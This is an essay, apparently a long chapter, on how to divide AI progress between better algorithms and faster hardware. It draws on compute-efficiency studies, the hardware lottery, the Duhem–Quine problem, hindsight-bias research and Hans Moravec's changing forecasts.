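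A more complete test would run old and new programs on both old and new machines. Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider did this in 2020 for programs that decide whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, a problem known as SAT. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), they ran 2019 solvers on 1999 hardware and early-2000s solvers on 2019 hardware. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems, so better programs and better machines had helped SAT solving about equally over those 20 years.

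### Dividing the gains in six fields

Historical records cover more fields than these experiments do, but they give less control over the inputs. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected figures for SAT solving, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. She subtracted the estimated contribution of faster machines from the overall improvement in each field. The remaining gains, which came from better algorithms, were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as the gains from hardware.

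Chess programs had gained around 50 rating points a year for four decades, and hardware seemed to account for about half of that. The record for the largest number factored had grown by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, while computing power rose ten-thousand-fold. Grace could not tell how much of that progress in factoring came from hardware.

Grace's choice of evidence also affects the answer. In competitions with problems chosen beforehand, SAT solvers improved by only 5 to 15 percent a year. Studies using problems chosen afterwards found much faster progress. People often publish such studies about fields in which algorithms did well, and Grace recommended treating many of the estimates as optimistic. For machine learning, where accuracy also depends on data, she found mostly diminishing gains in percentage accuracy and no clear division between the contributions of hardware and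 algorithms.

### Ho and colleagues on language models

Ho and colleagues attempted a division for language models with a version of the Chinchilla formula. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, and assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data:

$$L = \frac{A}{\left(N e^{at}\right)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left(D e^{bt}\right)^{\beta}}$$

L, N and D are the loss, parameters and training tokens, as before, and t is the number of years since a reference date. The rates a and b measure how quickly better methods increase the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data. If a is 0.5, for example, a model published two years later performs as if it had e^1, or about 2.7, times as many parameters.

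"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent range of roughly 5 to 14 months. This is much faster than Moore's law. Growth in compute still contributed more to the improvement than better methods did. Over the period studied, better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000, while the compute used grew by a factor of about 10 million. Measured in powers of ten, methods account for a little under 40 percent of the combined gain.

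The formula uses a model's publication date as a proxy for the quality of its methods, which assumes that all laboratories in a given year are equally good. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), later written by a member of Ho's group, calls this assumption "clearly false". The companies with the most compute may also have the best methods, in which case a statistical model can fail to separate their effects. The article also reports Parker Whitfill's objection that the true rate of improvement could be as much as nine times slower.

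The formula also assumes that a method saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one.

### Gundlach and colleagues on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They first removed individual improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the improvements, including the switch to the transformer itself, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so their savings partly overlapped.

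Nothing in these small models came close to a 22,000-fold saving, so the group trained models of different sizes to see whether any of the savings grew with scale. They compared modern transformers with early ones and with the LSTM (long short-term memory), an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read.

Modern and early transformers improved with compute at nearly the same rate, so the later refinements saved about the same proportion at every size tested. The LSTM improved more slowly than either. Suppose that the reducible part of the loss falls in proportion to C^(−p) for an LSTM and C^(−q) for a transformer, where C is compute. The saving from using the transformer is then:

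$$\text{saving}(C) = k\,C^{\,q/p-1}$$

Here k is a constant. If q is 30 percent larger than p, the saving grows about eightfold each time compute grows a thousandfold. In the group's experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

The group extended these lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, a typical compute budget for notable models of 2023, and estimated that the changes together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3,360. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounted for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7, and everything else for about 2.6. The first two, which depend on scale, made up 88 percent of the total in logarithmic terms.

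At 10^16 FLOPs, the ideas together reduced the computation needed by a factor of only about 20. A desktop computer of 2000 would have taken about four months to do that much computation. For a researcher with such a machine, more than a decade of ideas about language models would have helped less than ten years of Moore's law, which gives a factor of 32. This is a good reason to name a scale when asking what share of the progress came from ideas.

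The LSTM experiments used less than about 10^17 FLOPs, so Gundlach and colleagues extended their results by five powers of ten, which the Epoch AI author called "heroically extrapolating". They found that the two changes still accounted for most of the gain if the difference between the exponents was 25 percent larger or smaller. They also warned that researchers know little about how best to scale up an LSTM, and that better settings might narrow the gap. Their total is about 6.5 times smaller than the estimate it was meant to explain, and they ran no experiments on training data quality.

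### Replies in 2026

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepted most of this in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), but called the 8-month halving mostly "a weird artifact" of the method behind it. He imagined everyone switching to transformers in 2018 and then changing only the size of their models. Because the advantage of transformers over LSTMs grows with size, a study comparing later models with LSTMs would record steady algorithmic progress even if nobody had a new idea after the switch.

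*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also accepts the finding, and expresses an extreme version of it in a formula. The usual model calculates capability as A × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. The alternative is min(A, T) × T. If A is 100 and T is 10, the usual model gives a capability of 1,000 and the alternative gives 100. In the alternative model, doubling T quadruples capability, but raising A to 1,000 changes nothing because there is not enough compute to use the better algorithms.

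Cunningham and his colleagues also suggested that researchers may have developed methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. With slower hardware, they might have looked for methods suited to small machines, and found some. Harpy's beam search and LeCun's shared connections are examples of such methods from earlier decades. The small gains at 10^16 FLOPs may therefore understate what researchers could have achieved if they had expected to stay at that scale.

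Other recent work suggests that the transformer is not the only design whose advantage grows with scale. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes a design that adds layers during training. At 10^20 FLOPs, it matched a standard transformer with 1.55 times less compute, and the advantage grew with scale.

Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han examined training data, which Gundlach's group had left out. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), they took model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, trained the designs on the different collections, and tested the models on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOPs, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Combining the newest design with the newest data reduced it by a factor of about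 15 over six years, or 1.57 per year, well short of the 44 expected from multiplying the two reductions.

Patel and Han still thought research on model designs had mattered, mainly because it kept very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that small experiments cannot measure. They also suspected that careful filtering of text helps small models most, because small models have less room for useless material. Filtering takes ideas about what to keep, and often compute to test them, so a saving from better data is not evidence that ideas or compute matter little.

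### The cost of finding the idea

Every experimenter in this section already knew which methods worked. Karpathy could choose from 33 years of published results, and he still tried a few changes that did not help. Each attempt took a few minutes at most. A researcher using LeCun's workstation would have needed 300 days for a hundred attempts at three days each, with no list of successful methods to choose from.

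Modern hardware also helped to develop the chess program Stockfish. Since 2013, its developers have tested proposed changes by having volunteers' computers play the new version against the old one, often for tens of thousands of games. They reject most of the proposals. A modern processor core is several hundred times as fast as a 486, so a test that takes one core a week would have taken a 486 several years. Hippke showed that a 486 with enough memory could have run Stockfish, but his calculation leaves out the computing used to develop it.

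Small-scale tests can also mislead. Gundlach and colleagues note that a scale-dependent method may look only modestly useful in a small experiment, and that some methods could even make small models worse and large ones better. Conversely, Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". In both cases, a researcher needs a large machine to find out which ideas are useful.

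The Chinchilla correction is a well-documented example. DeepMind had to train hundreds of models to find a rule that anyone can now apply for free. Byrnes suggests that the mistake lasted two years partly because these experiments were expensive, and partly because the mistake did little harm until training runs became very large.

An experiment that counts only the final training run understates how much hardware an idea required. At recent AI companies, final runs use only about a tenth of the research compute. Nobody has a comparable figure for 1975 or 1989.

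Efficiency studies also understate the value of ideas. Hernandez and Brown could calculate a 44-fold reduction in training compute only because AlexNet already existed. They warned that their method gives no credit for the work that first made a result possible. Comparing that work with earlier methods would often give an astronomical number, or none at all. For example, a single unit cannot learn XOR with any amount of compute, so the reduction from backpropagation is infinite.

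A fairer experiment would give a group of researchers a 1989 workstation and the publications of that year, and measure how long they took to improve LeCun's network. They would have to choose their own ideas and spend computing time on the ones that failed. It would be hard to find competent volunteers who didn't already know later techniques such as dropout.

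## Why researchers could not tell at the time

A researcher in 1975 or 1989 did not know what techniques would come later and so could not try them. If a program failed, the cause might have been a slow machine, the wrong method, too little training data or faulty code, and any of these could produce the same disappointing result.

### The Duhem–Quine problem

Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Duhem argued that a physicist never tests a hypothesis on its own. A prediction follows only from the hypothesis together with other assumptions, such as how the instruments work. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions must be false, but the experiment doesn't show which.

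The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates the problem with two planets. When Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth planet would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also departed from its predicted orbit, they proposed another planet, called Vulcan, but it does not exist, and the error was in Newton's theory.

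Suppose a researcher in 1985 trains a neural network to recognise spoken words, and it fails. She had assumed that the method could learn the task, that the computer was fast enough, that she had enough recordings and that her code was correct. She can conclude from the failure only that at least one of these assumptions was false, which leaves 15 of the 16 possible combinations of true and false.

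The philosopher Larry Laudan rightly objected that some of the logically possible explanations are much more reasonable than others, but which ones seem reasonable depends on what a researcher believed beforehand. Two researchers might both give the method an even chance of being sound, both be 90 percent sure of the data and of the code, and disagree only about the computer. If the four assumptions are independent and the program works only when all of them hold, the failure changes their opinions as follows.

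| | Thinks the method is unsound | Thinks the computer is too slow |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the computer | From 50 to 79 percent | From 10 to 16 percent |
| Distrusts the computer | From 50 to 52 percent | From 90 to 94 percent |

The first researcher will probably abandon the method, while the second has learned almost nothing about it. Something similar happened in 1998, when Włodzisław Duch, a Polish researcher commenting alongside Hanson, said that Japan's Fifth Generation project had stressed logical inferences per second and "not much came out of it", so he doubted that speed would solve AI's classic problems. Moravec replied that a mouse could not reach human intelligence either, although its brain is only a thousand times smaller than a human's. Computers, he said, had fallen short of the human brain by a factor of a hundred million.

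Faulty code can also look like a hardware limit. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to using AI programs for research, describes one such program that ran out of memory during an experiment and concluded that the method "doesn't scale". The code was storing a large matrix it did not need. Once this was fixed, the method ran and clearly beat the competing method. A researcher in the 1970s, when computers routinely ran out of memory, would have had even less reason to suspect the code.

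### Two methods whose errors cross

Even with correct code and plenty of data, a small trial can favour the wrong method. Suppose method A has an error of C^−0.05 and method B an error of 2C^−0.10, both in arbitrary units, where C is compute measured in multiples of what the laboratory's machine can supply for a trial.

| Compute, C | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
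| 2^20, about a million | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 billion | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The two errors are equal when C^0.05 = 2, or C = 2^20. If one unit is an hour on the laboratory's machine, reaching that point would take 120 years. If the researchers could double their computing power every year, they would get there in 20 years, but they would have got no closer during Moravec's one-MIPS plateau. No trial they could practically run would have favoured B, so dropping it would have been sensible.

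Researchers who had dropped B would also underrate faster computers. A thousandfold increase in compute halves B's error but reduces A's by only 29 percent, and a good new idea might achieve that smaller reduction with much less compute. A laboratory that used only method A could truthfully report that compute made little difference to its results.

The example is artificial, but Gundlach and colleagues measured this kind of difference between the LSTM and the transformer. Most methods that did badly are probably worse at every scale, and supporters of any of them could have asked for a larger computer, so this finding does not mean that researchers should have kept them all.

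### What a fixed machine teaches

Researchers mostly learn what matters by changing something and looking at the result. Somebody who worked on the same PDP-10 for most of the 1970s could change her program every day but could hardly ever change the machine. Nearly every improvement she saw would therefore have come from an idea, whether faster hardware would have helped a great deal or not at all.

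Researchers also chose problems to suit their machines, which was Hanson's second objection to Moravec. Progress had followed computer speed in chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had long avoided these fields because they seemed limited by speed, and had preferred problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew. They attributed slow progress on those problems to the huge amount of knowledge still to be encoded. Hanson asked why anyone should expect progress on them to follow computer speed as well.

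Moravec replied that Newell, Simon and McCarthy had made a "giant mistake" in hoping to reach full intelligence by "skimming off the conscious surface of human thought". He wrote that most of intelligence was unconscious and needed trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson then asked whether researchers would acquire that knowledge as fast as hardware improved. Moravec did not quite answer. He repeated that computing power determined the pace of progress, but admitted that bigger systems would take far more experiments and data gathering than anyone had yet attempted.

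In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec argued against the view that hardware was already sufficient. He conceded that this view "can seem plausible for reasoning" but called it preposterous for sensing, because eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data every second. A vision researcher ran into hardware limits right away, whereas someone working on logic might not reach them for years. Each could have good evidence about one part of AI and wrongly generalise from it to the rest.

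### Money and prestige

Moravec also thought that his colleagues had motives for ignoring the problem. Besides wishful thinking and fear for their funding, Moravec accused the field in 1976 of "scientific snobbery". Many of its most influential members, he wrote, wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics. They hoped to discover the laws of intelligence, after which building an intelligent machine would be trivial, and they looked down on anyone who suggested that the problem was one of engineering and scale. He asked where space travel would be if the rocket pioneers had first searched for universal laws of rocket construction. (The comparison is unfair to the theorists, since rocket builders had been able to use Newton's laws from the start.)

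Concerns about funding plausibly discouraged researchers from accepting that their computers were far too slow. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that his estimate, first written up in 1974, called for about a trillion operations per second, a million times what AI researchers had. He thought a project on the scale of the Apollo moon landings might supply this in ten years for a few billion dollars. Others found the estimate "horribly pessimistic". A laboratory director who accepted it would have had to ask for a million-dollar PDP-10 while admitting that the machine was a million times too slow.

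Such motives may not explain much, however. Moravec himself later gave them less weight, telling Hanson in 1998 that the belief that more power was unnecessary was only a minor reason why AI had small computers, and that the major one was a lack of money. The incentives also did not always favour playing hardware down. In the 1980s the American and Japanese governments were paying for fast machines, and a researcher could profit from saying that AI needed them. Moravec had his own interest in emphasising hardware, since he worked on vision, which needed more computing than almost anything else, and had designed a machine with a million processors.

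Some of the people he criticised also held to their opinion when they had little to gain from it. The Foresight Institute's *HEPP human equivalent processing power*, from around 2009, reports that Minsky still insisted that available processing power was adequate for AI. The article takes this to mean a top-end personal computer, which it puts at about 10^11 operations per second, a thousandth of Moravec's later figure for the brain. Minsky had been famous for decades by then, which makes it easier to believe that he meant it.

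Institutions can have a similar effect without anyone hiding an opinion. In a 1996 article on the perceptron controversy, the sociologist Mikel Olazaran argues that the official view that neural networks had no future and that researchers had to abandon them arose as symbolic AI became an established field, with its own authorities and system for distributing resources. Researchers closer to the work could interpret the same results in more than one way. If funders support the approach that does best on existing machines, students learn that approach, and after some years few people are left to try the others on a better machine.

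### Pooling the computers

Giving a few researchers much bigger machines would have varied the one input that stayed constant during the plateau. Moravec had told Hanson that giving all the equipment to one percent of the sites would gain those sites about seven years but lose AI 90 percent of its funding. Hanson objected that one percent of the researchers sharing a tenth of the money would still have ten times as much each, so by Moravec's reasoning AI should have advanced faster even after such a cut. He asked whether Moravec recommended the plan.

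Moravec replied with the model in which a thousand researchers get human-level hardware in year 20. Dismissing half of them brings the date forward to year 19, or to year 17 if only 125 remain and year 14 if only ten do. He seems to have redistributed only the money for the dismissed researchers' computers. If the funder also spent their salaries on hardware, each date would be up to a year earlier.

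The gains are small because the model assumes that the price of computing halves every year, so anyone who waits seven years can buy a hundred times as much for the same money. Hanson concluded that in the extreme case, where adding researchers never made each of them less productive, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people when the hardware became cheap enough.

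But the model describes the 1990s, and Hanson asked about the years before. By Moravec's own account, robotics researchers reached 100 MIPS only in the mid-1990s, on expensive workstations, so a laboratory with that speed in 1970 would have been about 25 years ahead rather than seven.

Moravec also said that all the money spent on AI over decades, "the few millions", could not have bought a serious supercomputer and kept it running. His own 1978 figures make this doubtful, since the largest scientific computers were 100 times as fast as the original PDP-10 but cost only about twenty times as much. Twenty laboratories could in principle have shared one and had five times as much computing each, or taken turns and had 100 times as much for two or three weeks a year. But they would have lost the time-sharing and programming languages for which they had chosen the PDP-10, and the upkeep would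 have been expensive.

### The hardware lottery

Besides being faster or slower, a computer can suit one method better than another. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, describes this as a lottery, which an idea wins if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals.

Hooker's earliest example is Charles Babbage's analytical engine of 1837, which could in theory have carried out any computation. Babbage never built it, partly because he could not get parts made precisely enough. When he died in 1871, nobody took up the work, and engineers had to rediscover ideas such as conditional branching a century later.

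Hooker's main example is neural networks. An ordinary processor fetches its data from memory through a single channel, so it is poorly suited to multiplying the large tables of numbers in a neural network. Graphics processors, developed for games and films, happened to be good at it. She compares a 2012 Google project, which used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats, with a project a year later that did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors.

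Software can have the same effect. Lisp and Prolog, the standard AI languages until the 1990s, suited programs that handled logical expressions but made neural networks awkward to write. Hooker thinks this partly explains why symbolic AI stayed popular for so long.

The two methods from earlier show how much a suitable machine can matter. If a new chip runs method B 40 times faster, roughly the speedup Cireşan and his colleagues got from their graphics card, and does nothing for method A, the point at which B catches up falls from 2^20 units of compute to 2^20 / 40^2, or about 655. B is now worth trying in a well-equipped laboratory, although nobody has improved either method.

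It is less clear that neural networks lost because of luck. A reader argues in a comment on *The Perceptron Controversy* that early computers reused the same circuits for every step to make the most of a small amount of expensive silicon. A machine with separate circuits for each part of a neural network would have needed far more silicon, probably more than anyone could pay for. If so, neural networks lost because they were too expensive to run, which is the ordinary hardware bottleneck.

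Some of Hooker's evidence is also weaker than it looks. She lists the Connection Machine among the computers suited to logic but poorly suited to neural networks, yet Blelloch and Rosenberg trained NETtalk several hundred times faster on one than on a VAX. She attributes the long delay after backpropagation "in large part" to unsuitable hardware, but AlexNet also needed a million labelled pictures, though she stresses that a breakthrough needs many things to go right at once.

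Another objection is that researchers can influence the design of hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) makes this point and advises them to write algorithms for new kinds of machine before these are widely available. Hillis designed his own computer in the 1980s, but few other researchers had the chance. Hooker puts the development of a new chip at two to three years and $30 million to $80 million, so a researcher usually has to persuade a manufacturer that many customers will want it.

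A good fit between methods and machines also has advantages. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) calls the hardware lottery "double-edged" because it concentrates effort on whatever existing hardware does well, as happened after AlexNet. Ideas that suit other hardware can lose out. Capsule networks, a 2017 design for recognising images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the chips companies build for standard neural networks. Hooker concedes that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and nobody knows whether capsule networks would have.

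### Evidence that researchers could have collected

Some possible explanations for a failure were easy to test. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends positive controls, which check whether an experimental set-up can produce a result that it should. A researcher whose network could not recognise speech could first have tried it on a problem that such networks were known to solve. If it failed there too, the code was probably at fault. She could also have trained the network on half of her recordings to find out whether data was the constraint. A large rise in the error would have suggested that more recordings were worth collecting.

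The same trick works for computing power. A laboratory in 1975 could not easily get a computer ten times faster, but it could always run a program for a tenth of the time and see how much worse the result was. With methods A and B, cutting the compute from 1 unit to a thousandth of a unit raises A's error from 1 to 1.4 and B's from 2 to 4. Researchers would have seen that B depended much more on compute, and by extending both trends they could have predicted that B would eventually have the lower error.

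Ken Thompson of Bell Labs made this kind of measurement for chess around 1980. He had versions of his program Belle play one another. They differed only in how many turns ahead they searched, and those that searched deeper were clearly stronger. Chess programmers therefore had good evidence that more speed would improve their programs, and they went to some trouble to get it. According to Moravec, they used supercomputers that were being tested before delivery to the weapons laboratories.

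To measure how performance changed with computing time, researchers needed a score. Chess had ratings, and speech recognition had error rates after 1971, but much of the research on vision, language and common sense had no agreed test, so researchers there could not make this measurement.

The predictions would also have been rough. Even if the researchers had measured each exponent to within 0.01, which is optimistic, the difference between the exponents could have been anywhere from 0.03 to 0.07. They could have concluded only that B would overtake A somewhere between 20,000 and 10 billion units of compute. The lines might also bend, and if B's error stopped falling at 0.6, B would never overtake A.

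The slow test that McCarthy proposed to Moravec could have shown that a program lacked only speed, but someone had to write the program first. Comparisons with the brain did not require a program, but their results varied too widely to settle the question. One of Anders Sandberg's estimates in 1998 was 10^16 instructions per second, which was 100 times Moravec's figure and 100,000 times the figure that the Foresight Institute attributed to Minsky.

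Even with a faster machine, a careful experimenter could have drawn the wrong conclusion. *The Agentic Researcher* gives the usual advice to change only one thing per experiment, because otherwise nobody can tell which change helped. If a laboratory using method A switches only to method B, its error doubles. If it switches only to a machine a billion times as powerful, its error falls to 0.35. On these results it would buy the machine and keep A, never discovering that B on the new machine gives 0.25. To discover that, it would have to test both methods on both machines, even though B had done worse on the old one.

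Researchers could get smaller increases in computing, at least by the 1990s. Moravec told Hanson that he and many others had run learning programs on a few dozen workstations for weeks at a time over the holidays, when nobody else was using them. Thirty workstations running for three weeks do about 1,260 times as much computing as one does in a twelve-hour night. With that much more computing, method B's error would still have been 40 percent higher than method A's.

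## How hindsight distorts the verdicts

Anyone who asks today whether hardware held AI back already knows that large neural networks on fast chips succeeded, and can't easily forget it. Since the 1970s psychologists have measured how much knowing an outcome changes people's judgement.

### Fischhoff's experiments

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments in which Israeli students read short passages about unfamiliar events, such as the war that began in 1814 between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students read only the passage. Others also read one of four possible outcomes, presented as what had happened. All of them then estimated, from the facts in the passage, how probable each outcome had been.

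| Outcome | Estimate by students who read no ending | Estimate by students who read this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34 percent | 57 percent |
| Gurkha victory | 21 percent | 38 percent |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32 percent | 48 percent |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12 percent | 27 percent |

The British won the war, so three of the four endings were false, but reading a false ending also raised students' estimates of how likely it had been. Across Fischhoff's four events, estimates rose by about 11 percentage points on average. Students also considered a fact more relevant if it fitted the ending they had read.

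A higher estimate can be justified, because an outcome is some evidence of how likely it was. Suppose a historian thinks the British had either an 80 percent or a 20 percent chance of winning and finds the two equally plausible, so her overall estimate is 50 percent. When she learns that they won, the higher figure becomes four times as plausible as the lower one, and her estimate should rise to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Someone who has seen AlexNet's results can likewise reasonably conclude that neural networks had better prospects in 1985 than most people thought, although nobody in 1985 had that evidence.

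In later experiments, Fischhoff separated the reasonable inference from the mistake by asking students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, or to estimate the answers of other students who did not know it. Their answers still leaned towards the ending they had read.

Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth found a similar effect in people's memories of their own predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, students estimated the probabilities of possible events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months later, they tried to recall their estimates. About three quarters remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened.

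In 2004 Rebecca Guilbault and three colleagues combined 95 studies of hindsight bias and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If estimates follow a normal distribution, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65 percent of people who don't. In 2021 Gilad Feldman and his colleagues repeated one of Fischhoff's 1975 experiments with almost 900 people and found a larger effect, of about 0.6 standard deviations. In a further study they described the replication to people, and those who knew it had succeeded rated its success as more likely than those who didn't know.

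These effects are moderate, and researchers measured them mostly in people who had no stake in the answer and only a few minutes to think about it. A historian of AI can reduce the bias by checking what people wrote in 1976, but may also have a reputation that depends on the verdict.

### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

In a 2012 review, Neal Roese and Kathleen Vohs divided hindsight bias into false memory ("I said it would happen"), a sense of inevitability ("it had to happen") and a sense of foreseeability ("I knew it would happen"). These can occur separately. For example, an eclipse 5,000 years ago was inevitable, but most people alive then could not have foreseen it.

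Even a careful witness can misremember his own predictions. In 2004 Moravec recalled predicting in the mid-1980s that a $10,000 computer would perform ten trillion operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. But in his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, he predicted that speed in a $1,000 personal computer by 2030 and in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010. The discrepancy is small and doesn't make him look better, but it shows why his recollections cannot replace the book as evidence of what he predicted.

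When an outcome feels inevitable, people overlook the accidents that helped produce it. AlexNet depended on a market for computer games that paid for the development of graphics processors, on millions of strangers who had put photographs on the web, and on Fei-Fei Li's persistence with ImageNet. The claim that learning was bound to win once computers were fast enough leaves these out. If any of them had been missing, something else might have taken its place, but perhaps years later.

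Felt foreseeability matters most for judging people, because nobody can fairly blame McCarthy for missing something that he had no means of seeing.

The best-known remedy is to explain how the other outcome could have happened. Paul Slovic and Fischhoff found in 1977 that this reduced the bias, and Hal Arkes and his colleagues found in 1988 that neuropsychologists judging a medical case were less biased if they first had to give a reason for each possible diagnosis. A few reasons work better than many. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found in 2002 that people who had to list ten ways events might have gone differently became more convinced that the actual outcome had been likely, apparently because they found the list hard to complete.

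For AI, the exercise means explaining how McCarthy could have been right. Suppose chips had stopped improving in the 1990s and researchers had kept looking for programs that suited a desktop computer. They might have found a way for programs to learn from a few examples, as children seem to, and a modest machine might have been enough to run them. Historians would quote McCarthy's 1976 comments as prophecy and describe Moravec's million processors as a typical extravagance of the period. Chess did turn out partly this way, judging by Hippke's tests of Stockfish at the speed of a 1994 computer. Even if this alternative history is unlikely, it is consistent with what people knew in 1976, so those facts did not settle the question.

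### Four senses of "known"

Much of the argument about who knew what, and when, arises because "known" can mean that somebody had stated an idea, argued for it with numbers or a derivation, demonstrated that it worked, or persuaded most of the field to accept it. These steps can be decades apart.

| | Backpropagation can train networks with several layers | AI needs far more compute than researchers have |
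|---|---|---|
| Stated | 1962, Rosenblatt | 1962, Good, as a suspicion |
| Argued with numbers or a derivation | 1970, Linnainmaa, for calculations in general; 1974, Werbos, for models that learn from data | 1960s, Good; 1974 to 1976, Moravec |
| Demonstrated | 1986 on small problems; 2012 on large photographs | 1970s to 1997 for chess; 2010 to 2012 for recognising images; 2020 for language |
| Generally accepted | Late 1980s among neural-network researchers; after 2012 across AI | Early 2020s, roughly |

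Rosenblatt used the phrase "back-propagating error correction" in a 1962 book, but his threshold units had no useful slopes to calculate with. Engineers who planned flight paths were already passing corrections backwards through a series of steps. In his 1970 master's thesis in Helsinki, Seppo Linnainmaa described an efficient way to work backwards through any long calculation and find how much each step affects the result. He wanted to track rounding errors, not to train neural networks. Paul Werbos derived the method for models that learn from data in his 1974 Harvard thesis and applied it to political forecasting. He published an application to neural networks in 1982. Yann LeCun and David Parker each described versions in 1985, a year before Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published theirs in *Nature*.

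A historian crediting the mathematics has good reason to choose 1970. But even a laboratory director who had read Linnainmaa's Finnish-language thesis by 1975 would have had no evidence that the method could teach a network anything useful. The 1986 paper provided some evidence, on tiny problems. Most vision researchers did not see that the same method could beat their own programs on photographs until AlexNet did so.

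Researchers can also abandon a method they had accepted. Many took up backpropagation in the late 1980s and gave up on it in the 1990s. In WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025), Hinton recalls that most people in AI and computer science thought a network needed a lot of innate structure, and that it was nonsense to expect one with random connection strengths to learn anything complicated. Hinton won that argument, so he is hardly a neutral witness to his opponents' views, but Moravec has since admitted to a similar opinion.

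The need for scale took even longer to gain acceptance. In MIT Technology Review's *Geoffrey Hinton tells us why he's now scared of the tech* (2023), Hinton says that he and his students got the first hints of what neural networks could do from their work on images and text, but that it had "taken a long time to sink in" that good results needed huge scale. By then he had been a leading advocate of neural networks for about forty years, so it seems harsh to blame symbolic AI researchers for missing this in 1980.

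Moravec's admirers can say that the importance of compute was known in 1976, because he had argued for it with numbers, while his critics can say that nobody knew it until 2012 or later, because nobody had demonstrated it for learning. Both are right, because they use "known" in different senses. They disagree only if one of them mixes the two senses, for example by blaming people in 1976 for rejecting something that nobody demonstrated until 2012.

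### Moravec's moving forecasts

Moravec's reputation rests largely on his predictions of when computers would match the brain. He revised them several times, as his 2004 account and his books show.

| Prediction from | Brain's speed, operations per second | Who would have such a computer | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A project like Apollo, with a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A project with as much effort as the weapons laboratories made | Late 1990s |
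| 1988, *Mind Children* | 10^13 | Buyers of a $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 |
| 1988, *Mind Children* | 10^13 | Buyers of a $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 |
| 1999, *Robot* | 10^14 | Buyers of a $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

The estimate for the brain rose a hundredfold while the forecast date moved more than four decades later, so it looks as if the forecaster keeps postponing it. In Robot Books' *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), the interviewer said that human-level robots had been forty years away in 1988 and were still forty years away, like fusion power. Moravec replied, "Patience," and added that fusion now seemed only ten years away.

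The numbers are more consistent than they look. In 1974 Moravec calculated that the price of transistors had been falling a hundredfold every decade. Going from a $3 billion project to a $1,000 computer requires the price to fall three-million-fold, which takes about 32 years at that rate. A hundredfold increase in the estimate for the brain adds another ten. Starting from 1984, the two changes together give 2026, close to his final date. Moravec had mostly stopped believing that anyone would pay billions of dollars for such a machine, whereas his view of how fast prices would fall hardly changed. (In the 2020s companies did pay billions, about forty years after he had first hoped for it.)

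His late-1990s forecast of the hardware that would be available by about 2030 has held up very well. In January 2025 Nvidia released a graphics card with a peak speed of about 10^14 arithmetic operations per second and a list price of $1,999, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 dollars. However, a graphics card is not a complete computer, and it reaches its peak speed only on highly parallel work.

But owners of that card do not have a human-level robot. Moravec compared the brain with a machine that runs a finished program, and training has turned out to need much more computation. OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 operations to train GPT-3, which would take a machine of 10^14 operations per second about 100 years. One of the factory training computers he imagined in 1998, a thousand times as powerful, would finish in about five weeks. So he anticipated the problem, but a date based on the price of a personal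 computer does not show when such a training computer will be affordable, or who will have the method and data to use it.

### What Moravec said in 2026

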